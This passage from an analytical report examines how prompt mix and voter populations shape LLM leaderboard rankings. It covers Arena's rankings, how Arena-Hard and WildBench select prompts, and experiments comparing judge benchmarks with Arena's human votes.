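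The company suspected that models do better when they continue from an answer in their own style. To test this, it looked at follow-ups in which the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller in these battles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

The Gemini result may also reflect voters' tastes. A visitor who reaches a follow-up after a Gemini win has just preferred a Gemini answer, and may well like another Gemini model's answers too. The comparison therefore changes both the text that the models receive and the people who judge them. The same problem affects the bonus for models from the same company that Arena found in its direct mode in 2026. People there choose the first model themselves, so the bonus may come from their tastes, the earlier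 text, or both. Arena's correction removes the average effect but doesn't identify its cause.

Whether follow-ups should count depends on the target population. A ranking based on first votes represents opening requests, while one based on all votes is closer to whole conversations, which is how many people use chatbots. But Arena switches to a new pair of models after every vote, whereas someone who uses Gemini all day gives it a history of its own answers. LMArena's evidence suggests that Gemini may perform better with that history than it does on Arena's follow-ups.

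### How far the rankings move

Arena's lists of 22 November 2026 allow a same-day comparison with far more votes than the earlier studies had. The overall list has 9.2 million votes and 427 models. The list for software and IT prompts has 3.1 million votes (Arena, 2026).

| Model | All prompts | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | Below 15 |
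| Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 47 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 244 | 291 |
| LLaMA 13B | 426 | 427 |

Models fall into broadly the same tiers in the overall and software rankings. The rank correlation is above 0.98 for the roughly 300 models, mostly older, whose places appear on both pages. Changing the mix of prompts does not make a 2023 model rank like a current one. Eleven of the overall top 15 are also in the software top 15, and the same two Gemini models lead both lists.

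Further down the top 15, the differences start to matter to a buyer. No OpenAI model is in the overall top 15, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both in the top 15 for software. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth overall and outside the top 15 for software, but it leads the creative-writing list from Arena (2026), which has 1.5 million votes. A buyer who wanted the top-ranked Claude model would therefore choose a different one for creative writing than for software.

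Some of these moves are small in points. Fifth and ninth place on the software list are only six points apart, so Claude Opus 5.5's lower rank there may mean very little. Others are larger. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is 46 points behind the leader overall but 20 behind in software. Software accounts for a third of the votes, so if the scores predict direct contests accurately, the model must be roughly 59 points behind on everything else.

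That calculation also shows why a high correlation between a slice's ranking and the overall ranking can be misleading. The overall ranking includes the slice, so a large slice makes the overall order more like its own. The ranking on software prompts would differ more from the ranking on all other prompts than from the overall ranking.

Models released years apart can differ by hundreds of points, too much for any plausible change in the prompt mix to reverse their order. The leading models differ by only a few points, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85 points higher on expert prompts than it did in general. The prompt mix can therefore be ignored when choosing between the first and fiftieth models, but anyone choosing among the top ten should look at the ranking on prompts most like their own work before the overall ranking.

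### Different prompts or different voters

Rankings on subsets of the votes don't isolate the effect of the prompts, because each visitor to Arena's text leaderboard judges answers to their own requests. When LMArena compares general and expert prompts, it is also comparing two groups of voters. The company sometimes describes the difference as what experts prefer, but it tags prompts as expert based on their text. A specialist may be stricter about errors than a student who pasted in the same question from an exam paper, and the votes don't show which of them was judging.

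Voters have room to differ even in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check the answers to mathematics problems and kept the 2,143 battles on which both checkers agreed. In 23% of these battles, only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67%, both answers were correct, but voters still picked a winner more than half the time. The winning answers were often concise or clearly structured. Minimax-m1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy. Engineers who want a quick result and pupils who need each step explained could rank the same models differently on the same problems.

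On contested political questions, the voters may matter more than the prompts. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answers that took a side won 54% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. Kimi-k2, the model that took sides most often, dropped 16 places on political and historical disputes, though the sample was small. Voters from another country might have preferred the same answers.

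Having one group of people judge answers to another group's prompts could separate the influence of the prompts from that of the voters. Arena's video rankings used to include votes by people who had not written the prompt, but its text ranking has no equivalent. Leaderboards that record users' professions can at least show who is voting. An analyst can reweight Arena's released votes to give medical questions as much weight as a hospital would, but the votes on those questions will still come from the Arena users who asked them.

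## How Arena-Hard and WildBench select prompts from real traffic

Analysts can sort Arena's votes by topic or difficulty after they are cast, but the designers of a judge benchmark must decide beforehand which kinds of prompts to include, because no model answers the ones they leave out. Arena-Hard and WildBench both start from requests that people typed to chatbots and keep at most one in 400. More than half of Arena-Hard's prompts are about coding, whereas no type of task makes up half of WildBench. The difference comes partly from who wrote the requests and partly from the filters.

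### Arena-Hard's pipeline

Arena-Hard's designers began with 200,000 prompts from Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English text. According to Arena's April 2024 post introducing the benchmark, they then converted each prompt into an embedding, clustered similar prompts, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise each cluster. This produced more than 4,000 topics.

Next, an AI model checked each prompt against seven criteria and gave it one point for each criterion it met. A month later, Arena's operators used the same criteria to define the "hard prompts" category on the live leaderboard. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) lists ten visitors' prompts with their labels. The table shows three of them: the question "what is cake", a request for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s, and a request for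 code that draws colliding waves of particles in GLSL, a graphics programming language.

| Criterion | What the model checks | Cake | Story | Graphics code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the prompt ask for a particular output? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Domain knowledge | Does it draw on a specific field? | No | No | Yes |
| Complexity | Does it have several parts, variables or levels of reasoning? | No | No | Yes |
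| Problem-solving | Does the model have to work out a solution? | No | No | Yes |
| Creativity | Does it call for some invention? | No | Yes | No |
| Technical accuracy | Does the answer have to be technically correct? | No | No | Yes |
| Real-world application | Does it relate to real-world uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A prompt needs at least 6 points to stay in the pool, and only the request for code has enough. The labels in the table come from Llama 3 70B, whereas Arena-Hard used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but the cake question and the story are both well below the cut-off.

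The cut-off of 6 is demanding because a prompt can miss only one criterion, so it must meet at least two of the three most technical ones: domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. A request for a short story or a wedding speech can be very hard to fulfil well and still meet none of these three. Prompts on everyday subjects can reach the cut-off if they call for precision. One of the ten examples, which asks how to mix a nutrient solution at home for growing lettuce, with exact amounts, also scores 6. In the larger set of 1 million Arena prompts that Li and colleagues labelled, about a fifth scored 6 or more.

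A second filter drops any topic whose prompts have an average score below 5. This cut-off comes from the designers' later paper on the pipeline. Their original post gives a stricter topic cut-off of 6 and mentions no separate cut-off for single prompts. Topics on game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one called "Design Styles and Influences" scored low.

The topic filter can also remove difficult prompts. Suppose a topic contains 100 requests for poems, of which 90 score 3 and the other ten score 6 because they ask for a strict metre and detailed knowledge of a historical period. The topic's average is 3.3, so the filter removes the whole topic, including the ten difficult requests. A coding request of the same difficulty would be kept because other requests in its topic also score high.

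Finally, the designers drew two prompts at random from each of 250 of the original 4,000 topics, or about 6% of them. The request for graphics code could still have been left out at this step. The 200,000 prompts average 50 per topic before filtering, and in a topic of that size with every prompt eligible, each has a 1 in 25 chance of selection.

The designers tested whether the seven criteria find prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. They sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. This supports the criteria as a measure of difficulty, although the judge belonged to the same model family as GPT-4.

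In the finished benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares each new model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. It judges every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and chooses among five verdicts so that a large win counts more than a narrow one. A full run takes 1,000 judgments and cost about $25 in 2024.

### WildChat and the people who used it

WildBench's prompts come from WildChat, a collection of more than 1 million conversations with two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4 (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024). The researchers hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Anyone could use them without an account if they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. The conversations came from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

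About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia, 10% in China and 5% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in the last three places, which may explain why nearly a third of the users were there. Others probably came because GPT-4 was free, or because they didn't want their names attached to their requests.

Zhao and colleagues warn of three biases in this audience. Hugging Face attracts people who work in computing. Reddit users shared the link in several of the site's forums, so members of those forums may be over-represented. Anonymity may also attract people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic, and one detector labelled most of its flagged messages sexual. One prompt designed to make the chatbot write explicit stories appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

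The researchers expected the Hugging Face audience to ask a lot of coding questions, but their own count suggests otherwise. They used an automatic classifier on the opening prompts of 1,000 conversations, and the resulting shares for English conversations were:

- writing, creative or otherwise: 61.9%
- analysis and explaining decisions: 13.6%
- coding: 6.7%
- factual information: 6.3%
- mathematical reasoning: 6.1%

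With a sample of about 1,000, the margin of error on the coding share is under 2 percentage points, so the share is clearly below the 19% or so of votes that Arena's own coding category held up to 2024. The writing share is more than twice the 28.1% in OpenAI's logs, although the two classifiers may define writing differently.

*WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, also suggests that WildChat leans towards writing. It found WildChat's prompts generally more creative than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations published by Arena's operators. For example, WildChat had a cluster of requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster on chemistry.

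### From WildChat to 1,024 tasks

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) first filtered out requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, near-duplicate requests, and conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than five turns. It kept only the last conversation from each device so that a few heavy users couldn't fill the benchmark with one kind of task.

Three AI models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, then rated each remaining task from "very easy" to "very hard". The researchers dropped a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They drew 1,500 of the rest at random, keeping the mix of task types close to WildChat's. Human reviewers then used short AI summaries to help them remove nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024.

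If WildChat had contained the three Arena prompts in the earlier table, two of them could have reached WildBench. "What is cake" is shorter than 10 tokens, so the first filter would have removed it. The graphics request would probably have passed. The story request is long enough, and it could have passed if just one of the three models had rated it harder than "easy". Arena-Hard excludes almost all such requests, whereas WildBench keeps those that an AI model rates as difficult enough.

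WildBench tasks can also include up to four earlier turns of conversation, which Arena-Hard leaves out. The last request in a WildBench task averages 979 characters, compared with 406 for Arena-Hard prompts. Much of that length comes from WildBench's source, WildChat, where users' messages average 296 tokens, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Checklists and scores

Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the questions, and people reviewed them. One task is to write a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the economic effects of a G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers whether the essay is long enough, whether the language is poetic, and whether it includes the historical references.

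The benchmark has two scores, both with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. WB-Reward compares the new model's answer with a baseline model's answer. A much better answer earns 1 point, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, with matching negative values for worse answers. The final score averages the results against three baselines of different strength. To limit the advantage of long answers, the researchers can count a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. In their tests, a limit of 500 characters produced the best agreement with human votes.

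WB-Score is cheaper because the judge grades one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. The formula subtracts 5 from this grade and doubles the result, so a barely acceptable answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 10. The published leaderboard multiplies these scores by ten.

Lin and colleagues define a model's WB-Score as its average over all the tasks. On their leaderboard for September 2024, however, the overall figures don't match any plain average of the scores for the five groups of tasks. They match a weighted average, with these weights:

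| Group of tasks | Weight | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 1.25 | 26% |
| Reasoning and planning | 1.25 | 26% |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 1 | 21% |
| Seeking information or advice | 0.75 | 16% |
| Creative tasks, including editing and role-play | 0.5 | 11% |

These weights reproduce the published overall scores for models as different as GPT-4o (59.3), Claude 3 Haiku (38.9) and Llama 2 7B (8.3). They largely undo the effort to preserve WildChat's mix of tasks. Writing makes up about 62% of WildChat's English conversations, but the group that contains most writing tasks accounts for only about 11% of the overall score.

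The weights given to the task groups can change which model ranks higher. DeepSeek-V2-Coder, a programming model, scored 45.7 overall and Qwen2-72B scored 44.5. If all five groups counted equally, Qwen2-72B would lead by 45.4 to 44.7. It scored 9 points higher on creative tasks, so giving those a larger share would widen its lead. The scores for each group are therefore more useful than the overall score to anyone who chooses WildBench for its realistic mix of tasks.

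### An audit of the topics

Lin and colleagues put coding and debugging at over 57% of Arena-Hard. Raju, Jain and colleagues at the AI company SambaNova reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024). They labelled example prompts by hand, then trained a classifier that compares a new prompt with the 40 most similar examples and assigns it to a category such as coding, law or Japanese. If those examples' categories vary too much, the prompt goes into a general category.

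Using a classifier, Raju and colleagues found that coding was over-represented in Arena-Hard, that general chat made up about 30%, and that law and medicine had few prompts. They attribute the surplus of coding to the search for the hardest prompts. When they applied the classifier to conversations from Arena's operators from April to June 2023, the mix looked like that of AlpacaEval, which is mostly general chat. This gives their explanation some support, because unfiltered traffic seems to have contained much less coding than the benchmark. But the conversations are older than those behind much of Arena-Hard, and the general category may include prompts in languages that the classifier couldn't recognise.

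The audit doesn't name a target population. A 57% coding share might suit a benchmark for software companies, but it is more than 13 times ChatGPT's 4.2%.

Arena's introductory post describes Arena-Hard as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving, as the selection criteria require, and acknowledges that using AI models to select prompts could bias the set. The later paper states more directly that the seven criteria may favour technical domains. This focus suits a test for telling strong models apart, but it is harder to reconcile with the post's other aim of covering a wide range of real-world topics. The 250 topics, like the 600 clusters in Arena's traffic, are evidence that the prompts are varied, but not that they are balanced.

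### Where each skew enters

| Step | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Arena visitors, with about 19% of votes on coding | WildChat users, with 6.7% coding and 61.9% writing |
| Language | English only | English only |
| Difficulty | At least 6 of 7 criteria, in a topic that averages at least 5 | Removes tasks that all three models rate as easy |
| Balance | Two prompts from each of 250 topics | One conversation per device, then shares of tasks close to WildChat's |
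| Finished set | Over 57% coding | No kind of task above half |

Compared with consumer ChatGPT, Arena attracts more coding questions and WildChat attracts more writing requests. Even a random sample of either would therefore fail to represent ordinary chatbot use. Later filtering could reduce the problem only by accident or by matching the prompts to a known target distribution.

The language filter removes non-English conversations, which make up more than half of WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that 478,498 of the 1,039,785 published transcripts, or 46%, are in English. In Arena, 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English, so the filter would have removed closer to a quarter. The filter's effect on topics is unknown because WildChat's published topic shares cover only English. For example, people in Moscow who wrote to the chatbot in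 Russian may have had quite different needs from those who wrote in English, who may have wanted help with English essays.

Most of Arena-Hard's coding surplus must enter after these two steps. If coding made up 19% of the source and 57% of the finished set, its odds rose from 0.23 to 1.33, so the whole pipeline made a coding prompt nearly six times as likely to be selected as a non-coding prompt. With Caoui's lower estimate of 14% for English prompts in the summer of 2024, the ratio would be about eight. Neither estimate covers exactly the 200,000 prompts used for Arena-Hard, but no plausible starting share would remove the effect.

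The difficulty filter is the obvious cause of the large share of coding prompts, since coding requests naturally meet the technical criteria. Taking two prompts from every topic may add to it. Suppose 3,000 coding prompts form 30 topics, because requests about Python, databases and web pages use different words, while 3,000 poetry prompts form only three. Two prompts per topic gives 60 coding prompts and six poetry prompts. Equal sampling prevents any single topic from dominating, but it selects more prompts from subjects that the clustering algorithm divides finely. The 57% figure describes only the finished benchmark, so it can't be used to work out how much each step contributed.

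WildBench's difficulty filter changes the mix of tasks less because WildBench restored each task's share afterwards. The filter still changes the requests within each kind of task. A benchmark can have the right share of information-seeking requests but include only complicated questions, whereas most people often ask simple ones. The minimum length has a similar effect, since it removes many short questions before any model rates their difficulty.

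Keeping one conversation per device gives someone who used the chatbot every day no more weight than someone who tried it once. This makes sense if the benchmark is meant to represent users, but a benchmark meant to represent all messages would give the daily user more weight. This filter alone probably removes most of WildChat's conversations, since the dataset averages about five per IP address.

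### Written and assembled prompts

The mix of prompts in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval doesn't depend on who visits a site. Researchers chose the mix of MT-Bench's 80 questions, one-eighth of which are on coding. AlpacaEval's designers assembled its 805 prompts from several existing collections of instructions for training or testing chatbots. Lin and colleagues criticise AlpacaEval for containing simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and more than 20 requests for recipes. By their count, over half of its prompts seek information, 6% concern coding and 3% mathematics.

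The criticism of AlpacaEval is fair if the aim is to separate strong models. But its coding share is much closer to ChatGPT's 4.2% than Arena-Hard's is, and recipe requests are a normal part of chatbot use. AlpacaEval's share of information-seeking prompts is far above ChatGPT's 21.3%, though, so the set as a whole doesn't represent consumer chat either. Real requests make a benchmark's wording and subjects more natural, but the prompt mix depends just as much on how those requests are selected.

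### Later versions and successors

Arena's team released a second version of Arena-Hard in spring 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page on Hugging Face shows updates to the collection that April and May. According to SourcePulse's software summary, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the new version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judges.

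The creative-writing part includes some of the requests that the original criteria exclude. Its 250 prompts make up a third of the 750 total, a share set by the designers rather than by a count of what people ask. Developers can report the two parts separately, which is safer than treating the combined set as a sample of chatbot use.

The AI company Cohere machine-translated the original 500 Arena-Hard prompts into 22 more languages to create m-ArenaHard. This allows comparisons of the same task across languages, but the translated prompts keep the original's technical mix. Translating an English speaker's question about a Python program into Turkish doesn't make it typical of what people ask in Turkish.

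Raju and colleagues instead assembled a set from many public collections. Its 1,573 prompts fall into 14 categories: coding, mathematics, law, medicine, finance, general chat and eight languages other than English. The categories are roughly equal in size, so law and medicine have enough prompts to be scored separately. The overall mix is arbitrary, since Slovenian and Serbian count about as much as coding, while Spanish and Chinese have no categories of their own.

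WildBench has changed less. Its designers published one version in March 2024 and another in May, and planned regular updates. The Allen Institute for AI still hosts the leaderboard in 2026, and its *WildBench* page still lists the second version. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* entry in a database of benchmark results covers 71 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated, meaning scores still have room to rise. WildBench's tasks date from a period when people used chatbots differently. On ChatGPT, for example, writing made up a much larger share of messages in mid-2024 than a year later.

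WildChat now includes conversations up to July 2025, which could supply a new benchmark, but the later data would need careful cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, first removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. It still found huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses late in the period, so it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

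The original Arena-Hard is also still in use. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, covers the 500-prompt version from 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge and the first GPT-4 as the baseline. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a page that collects published results, lists scores from September 2025 and January 2026 on the newer version. The two versions use different prompts and judges, so their scores aren't comparable. A result labelled only "Arena-Hard" could refer to either.

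Arena's team designed the pipeline so it could keep producing fresh prompts from live traffic, but developers have mostly used fixed lists. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* calls Arena-Hard a static benchmark, in contrast to the live leaderboard. Rerunning the pipeline with the same criteria and cut-offs would bring in new questions, but they would probably still be mostly technical.

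## Experiments: what prompt selection does to judge-benchmark rankings

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who designed Arena-Hard, tested its selection procedure on prompts from another source in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They used it to select 250 of 150,000 WildChat prompts, drew 250 WildChat prompts at random, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare models' answers on both sets. The ranking from the selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with Arena's, compared with 0.455 for the random prompts.

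The published percentages are consistent with a test of ten models. With ten models, 0.915 means a model is typically about one place away from its Arena rank, and 0.455 means about three places.

The selected prompts also had higher *separability*, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. It was 86.7% for the selected set and 75.6% for the random one. *Confidence agreement* also accounts for the order of the models in each pair. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate them. The average was 88.6% for the selected set and 36.4% for the random one.

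Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Arena's own traffic, with 20 models and two random samples of 500 prompts.

| Prompts | Separability | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 selected from WildChat | 86.7% | 88.6% | 0.915 |
| 250 random from WildChat | 75.6% | 36.4% | 0.455 |
| Arena-Hard's 500 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 0.947 |
| 500 random from Arena, first sample | 74.7% | 57.5% | 0.647 |
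| 500 random from Arena, second sample | 76.3% | 66.1% | 0.725 |

The two random Arena samples differ by 0.08, which gives a rough idea of how much chance matters with 500 prompts. The gap between them and Arena-Hard is about three times as large. The choice of labelling model hardly matters. When Llama 3 70B scored the prompts instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the resulting benchmark matched Arena's order of ten models as well as Arena-Hard did.

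The random Arena prompts were drawn before any filtering, so the comparison tests the whole pipeline. Some of the improvement may come from removing duplicates and prompts in other languages rather than from choosing difficult prompts.

### Noise, topics or the judge

Selection may simply remove noise, since easy prompts give the judge little basis for telling models apart. One of the paper's experiments supports this. As prompts met more of the seven selection criteria, the stronger model's lead widened in all three pairs: GPT-4 over Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large over Mixtral. In each pair, however, one model was probably better at nearly everything, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to two models with different strengths.

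Noise alone can't explain the WildChat result, because it would leave more pairs of models undecided but would almost never confidently put a pair in the wrong order. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the percentages imply that Arena separated 44 of them. The random set separated 34, agreeing with Arena on 25 and reversing nine. The selected set separated 39 and reversed none.

A second possibility is that selection makes the mix of prompts more like Arena's. WildChat has a large share of writing requests, but the selection criteria favour technical prompts, which are more common on Arena. Models that are better at coding than at writing would then rise in the ranking, as they do on Arena. This could account for the nine reversals.

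But it can't account for the random samples from Arena, which matched Arena's ranking much worse than Arena-Hard did. Apart from chance, those samples have nearly the same prompt mix as the traffic behind the ranking, while Arena-Hard is far more technical. If topics were all that mattered, the random samples should have matched the ranking better.

The main remaining difference between a ranking from a random Arena sample and Arena's own ranking is the judge, which is GPT-4 Turbo in the first and people in the second. On an easy or open-ended prompt, GPT-4 Turbo might consistently prefer the longer answer while people are split. Adding prompts reduces random errors but not the effect of a consistent preference. Selection may therefore work partly by finding prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo and people agree.

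There is some evidence that judges are more consistent on Arena-Hard's prompts than on AlpacaEval's. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare each pair of answers in both orders. They discarded comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order, which removed 58.3% on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. They used a different baseline model for each prompt set, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

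The judge probably isn't the whole explanation either. In the ten-model test with Llama's labels, each random Arena sample confidently reversed at most three pairs, compared with nine for the random WildChat prompts. WildChat's different topics may explain the difference, but the two tests may not have used the same ten models.

A larger experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could first run the same judge on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 random WildChat prompts. If noise is the main problem, the correlation with Arena should climb towards 0.915. If it levels off well below that, the difference is systematic. People would then vote on answers to the same random prompts. Votes that reproduced the judge's ranking would show that these prompts favour different models from Arena's prompts, whereas if the votes reproduced Arena's ranking, the judge would be the source of the difference.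 A further set of only difficult prompts, with WildChat's original mix of topics, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of topic.

AI judging of 4,000 prompts in both orders would cost $160 to $200 per model, based on the 2024 price of $20 to $25 for a run of Arena-Hard. The human votes would cost far more.

### Swapping the prompts under one judge

Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or to have reweighted a judge benchmark to match ordinary chatbot use and measured how the ranks change. In the closest study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and again on Arena-Hard's, with the same judge and scoring method each time. The table shows each ranking's correlation with Arena when the judge compared every pair of models and simply named the better answer.

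| Judge | AlpacaEval's prompts | Arena-Hard's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.525 | 0.744 |

In Gao and colleagues' main table, Arena-Hard's prompts give the higher correlation in 43 of the 48 combinations of judge, question format and scoring method, though they write that this is always the case. In the other five, Llama or Mixtral graded answers one at a time.

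Coding makes up about 6% of AlpacaEval and 57% of Arena-Hard. Yet with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the typical distance from a model's Arena rank only falls from 2.2 places with AlpacaEval to 1.8 with Arena-Hard. The weakest judge improves much more, which is consistent with technical prompts being easier to judge. A strong judge can apparently reproduce most of Arena's order without technical or especially difficult prompts. However, the researchers compared the two rankings with Arena's but not with each other, so the two sets could misrank different models.

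One reversal between benchmarks probably comes partly from the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO had a length-adjusted score of 44.7, while the much larger Llama 3 70B had 34.4. On Arena-Hard the larger model led by 41.1 to 33.8, and it also led on WildBench. The WildBench paper attributes the AlpacaEval result to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge. In WildBench's tests, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one at creative tasks and at providing information, which together make up more than half of AlpacaEval's prompts.

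Agreement with Arena also depends on how far apart the models are. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis on pairs with similar Arena scores, leaving out pairs that Arena couldn't separate. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 25 percentage points when they compared only models within about 40 Arena points of each other. The top 27 models on Arena in October 2026 were all within that range.

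### What the 98.6% refers to

Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's human preference ranking for hard English prompts, with style control applied to both. The correlation is 93.2% when Arena-Hard is compared with Arena's ranking for all English prompts, without style control. The next table gives the paper's correlations for the same 20 models.

| Arena ranking used as the reference | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
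|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Hard English prompts | 0.967 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.949 | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| The same, with style control on Arena-Hard too | 0.986 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The difference between 0.932 and 0.986 is larger than it looks. Arena-Hard orders about 19 of the 190 pairs differently from the general English ranking, but only about six differently from the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts.

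The first two rows help show how the selection of human-voted prompts affects the match between rankings. Both rows use the same Arena-Hard prompts and judge, but their reference rankings are based on different human votes. The match is closer with the hard-prompt ranking, as expected when the same seven criteria select both sets of prompts. Li and colleagues chose that ranking because it is similar to their benchmark. Some of the votes behind it may also be newer.

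Arena-Hard's advantage over its competitors depends on the reference ranking. Its lead over AlpacaEval is 0.013 when measured against the general English ranking, but 0.068 against the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts, even without style control on Arena-Hard itself. The first figure gives a developer who cares about everyday requests little reason to prefer Arena-Hard.

WildBench also used Arena's 20 May 2024 ranking for hard English prompts as its reference. Across 14 models, the correlation with that ranking was 0.978 for the pairwise WB-Reward and 0.943 for the cheaper WB-Score. On the same models, Arena-Hard reached 0.965 and AlpacaEval 0.960, or 0.924 with its length correction. These correlations all imply a typical error of 1 to 1.5 places. WildBench therefore matched the hard-prompt ranking about as well as Arena-Hard did, despite a much less technical mix of prompts.

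### Why agreement with Arena cannot validate the prompts

Most designers of judge benchmarks check their rankings against Arena's. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), a system that uses many AI models as judges, reports a 95% correlation with Arena. This comparison is a sensible test of the judge, because Arena has more human votes than anyone else, but it is a circular test of the prompts. Arena's ranking reflects its own prompt mix, so a benchmark can match it closely by reproducing any skew in that mix.

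A benchmark with more representative prompts could score worse on agreement with Arena. In the earlier invented example, model A leads when coding makes up 30% of prompts, as on Arena, and trails when it makes up 4.2%, as on ChatGPT. A benchmark with ChatGPT's coding share and a perfect judge would rank model B first. That order would be correct for consumers but would count as an error when compared with Arena's ranking.

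High agreement with Arena is also weak evidence that a benchmark's prompts are representative, because it is easy to achieve. Liu and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025. IFEval had the highest correlation of any single benchmark, 0.919, while Arena-Hard reached 0.905. IFEval needs no judge because its 541 prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a particular format. These prompts are not a sample of anyone's requests, but IFEval still agrees with Arena because models that follow formatting instructions well tend to be good in general. For the same reason, *Decentralized Arena* finds correlations above 0.85 between Arena and its own rankings for separate skills such as mathematics and science.

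Model training can also rely on the assumption that Arena's prompts are representative. *CHARM* (2025) uses Arena scores to adjust reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training. It assumes that Arena represents "a universal distribution of real-world prompts". If that is wrong, Arena's skew could affect the chatbots as well as their rankings.

Testing whether prompts are representative requires a reference from outside Arena. The simplest is a count of requests from the target population, such as ChatGPT's published topic shares. Votes by people from that population on their own requests are a better but more expensive reference.

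### A deliberately balanced set

Raju and colleagues tried to balance the prompts across subjects instead of selecting the hardest ones. They drew about 100 prompts for each category, removed poor ones by hand and added more to the categories that ended up too small. GPT-4o was both the judge and the baseline. They instructed the judge to penalise answers in the wrong language. For code, they also told it to put correctness before style, because it had been rewarding long explanations of worse programs.

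They tested ten models, and Arena separated all 45 pairs.

| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, 1,573 prompts | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Arena-Hard, 500 prompts | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| AlpacaEval, 805 prompts | 73.3% | 64.4% |

The balanced set separated 38 pairs of models and ranked every pair in the same order as Arena. This is another sign that an arbitrary mix of prompts can reproduce the broad order of models.

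Raju and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.915 for their own set and 0.187 for Arena-Hard, but the second figure is inconsistent with the table. Arena-Hard's percentages imply that it separated 36 pairs of models and put one of them in the wrong order. Even if all nine undecided pairs were in the wrong order too, the correlation would be at least 0.44.

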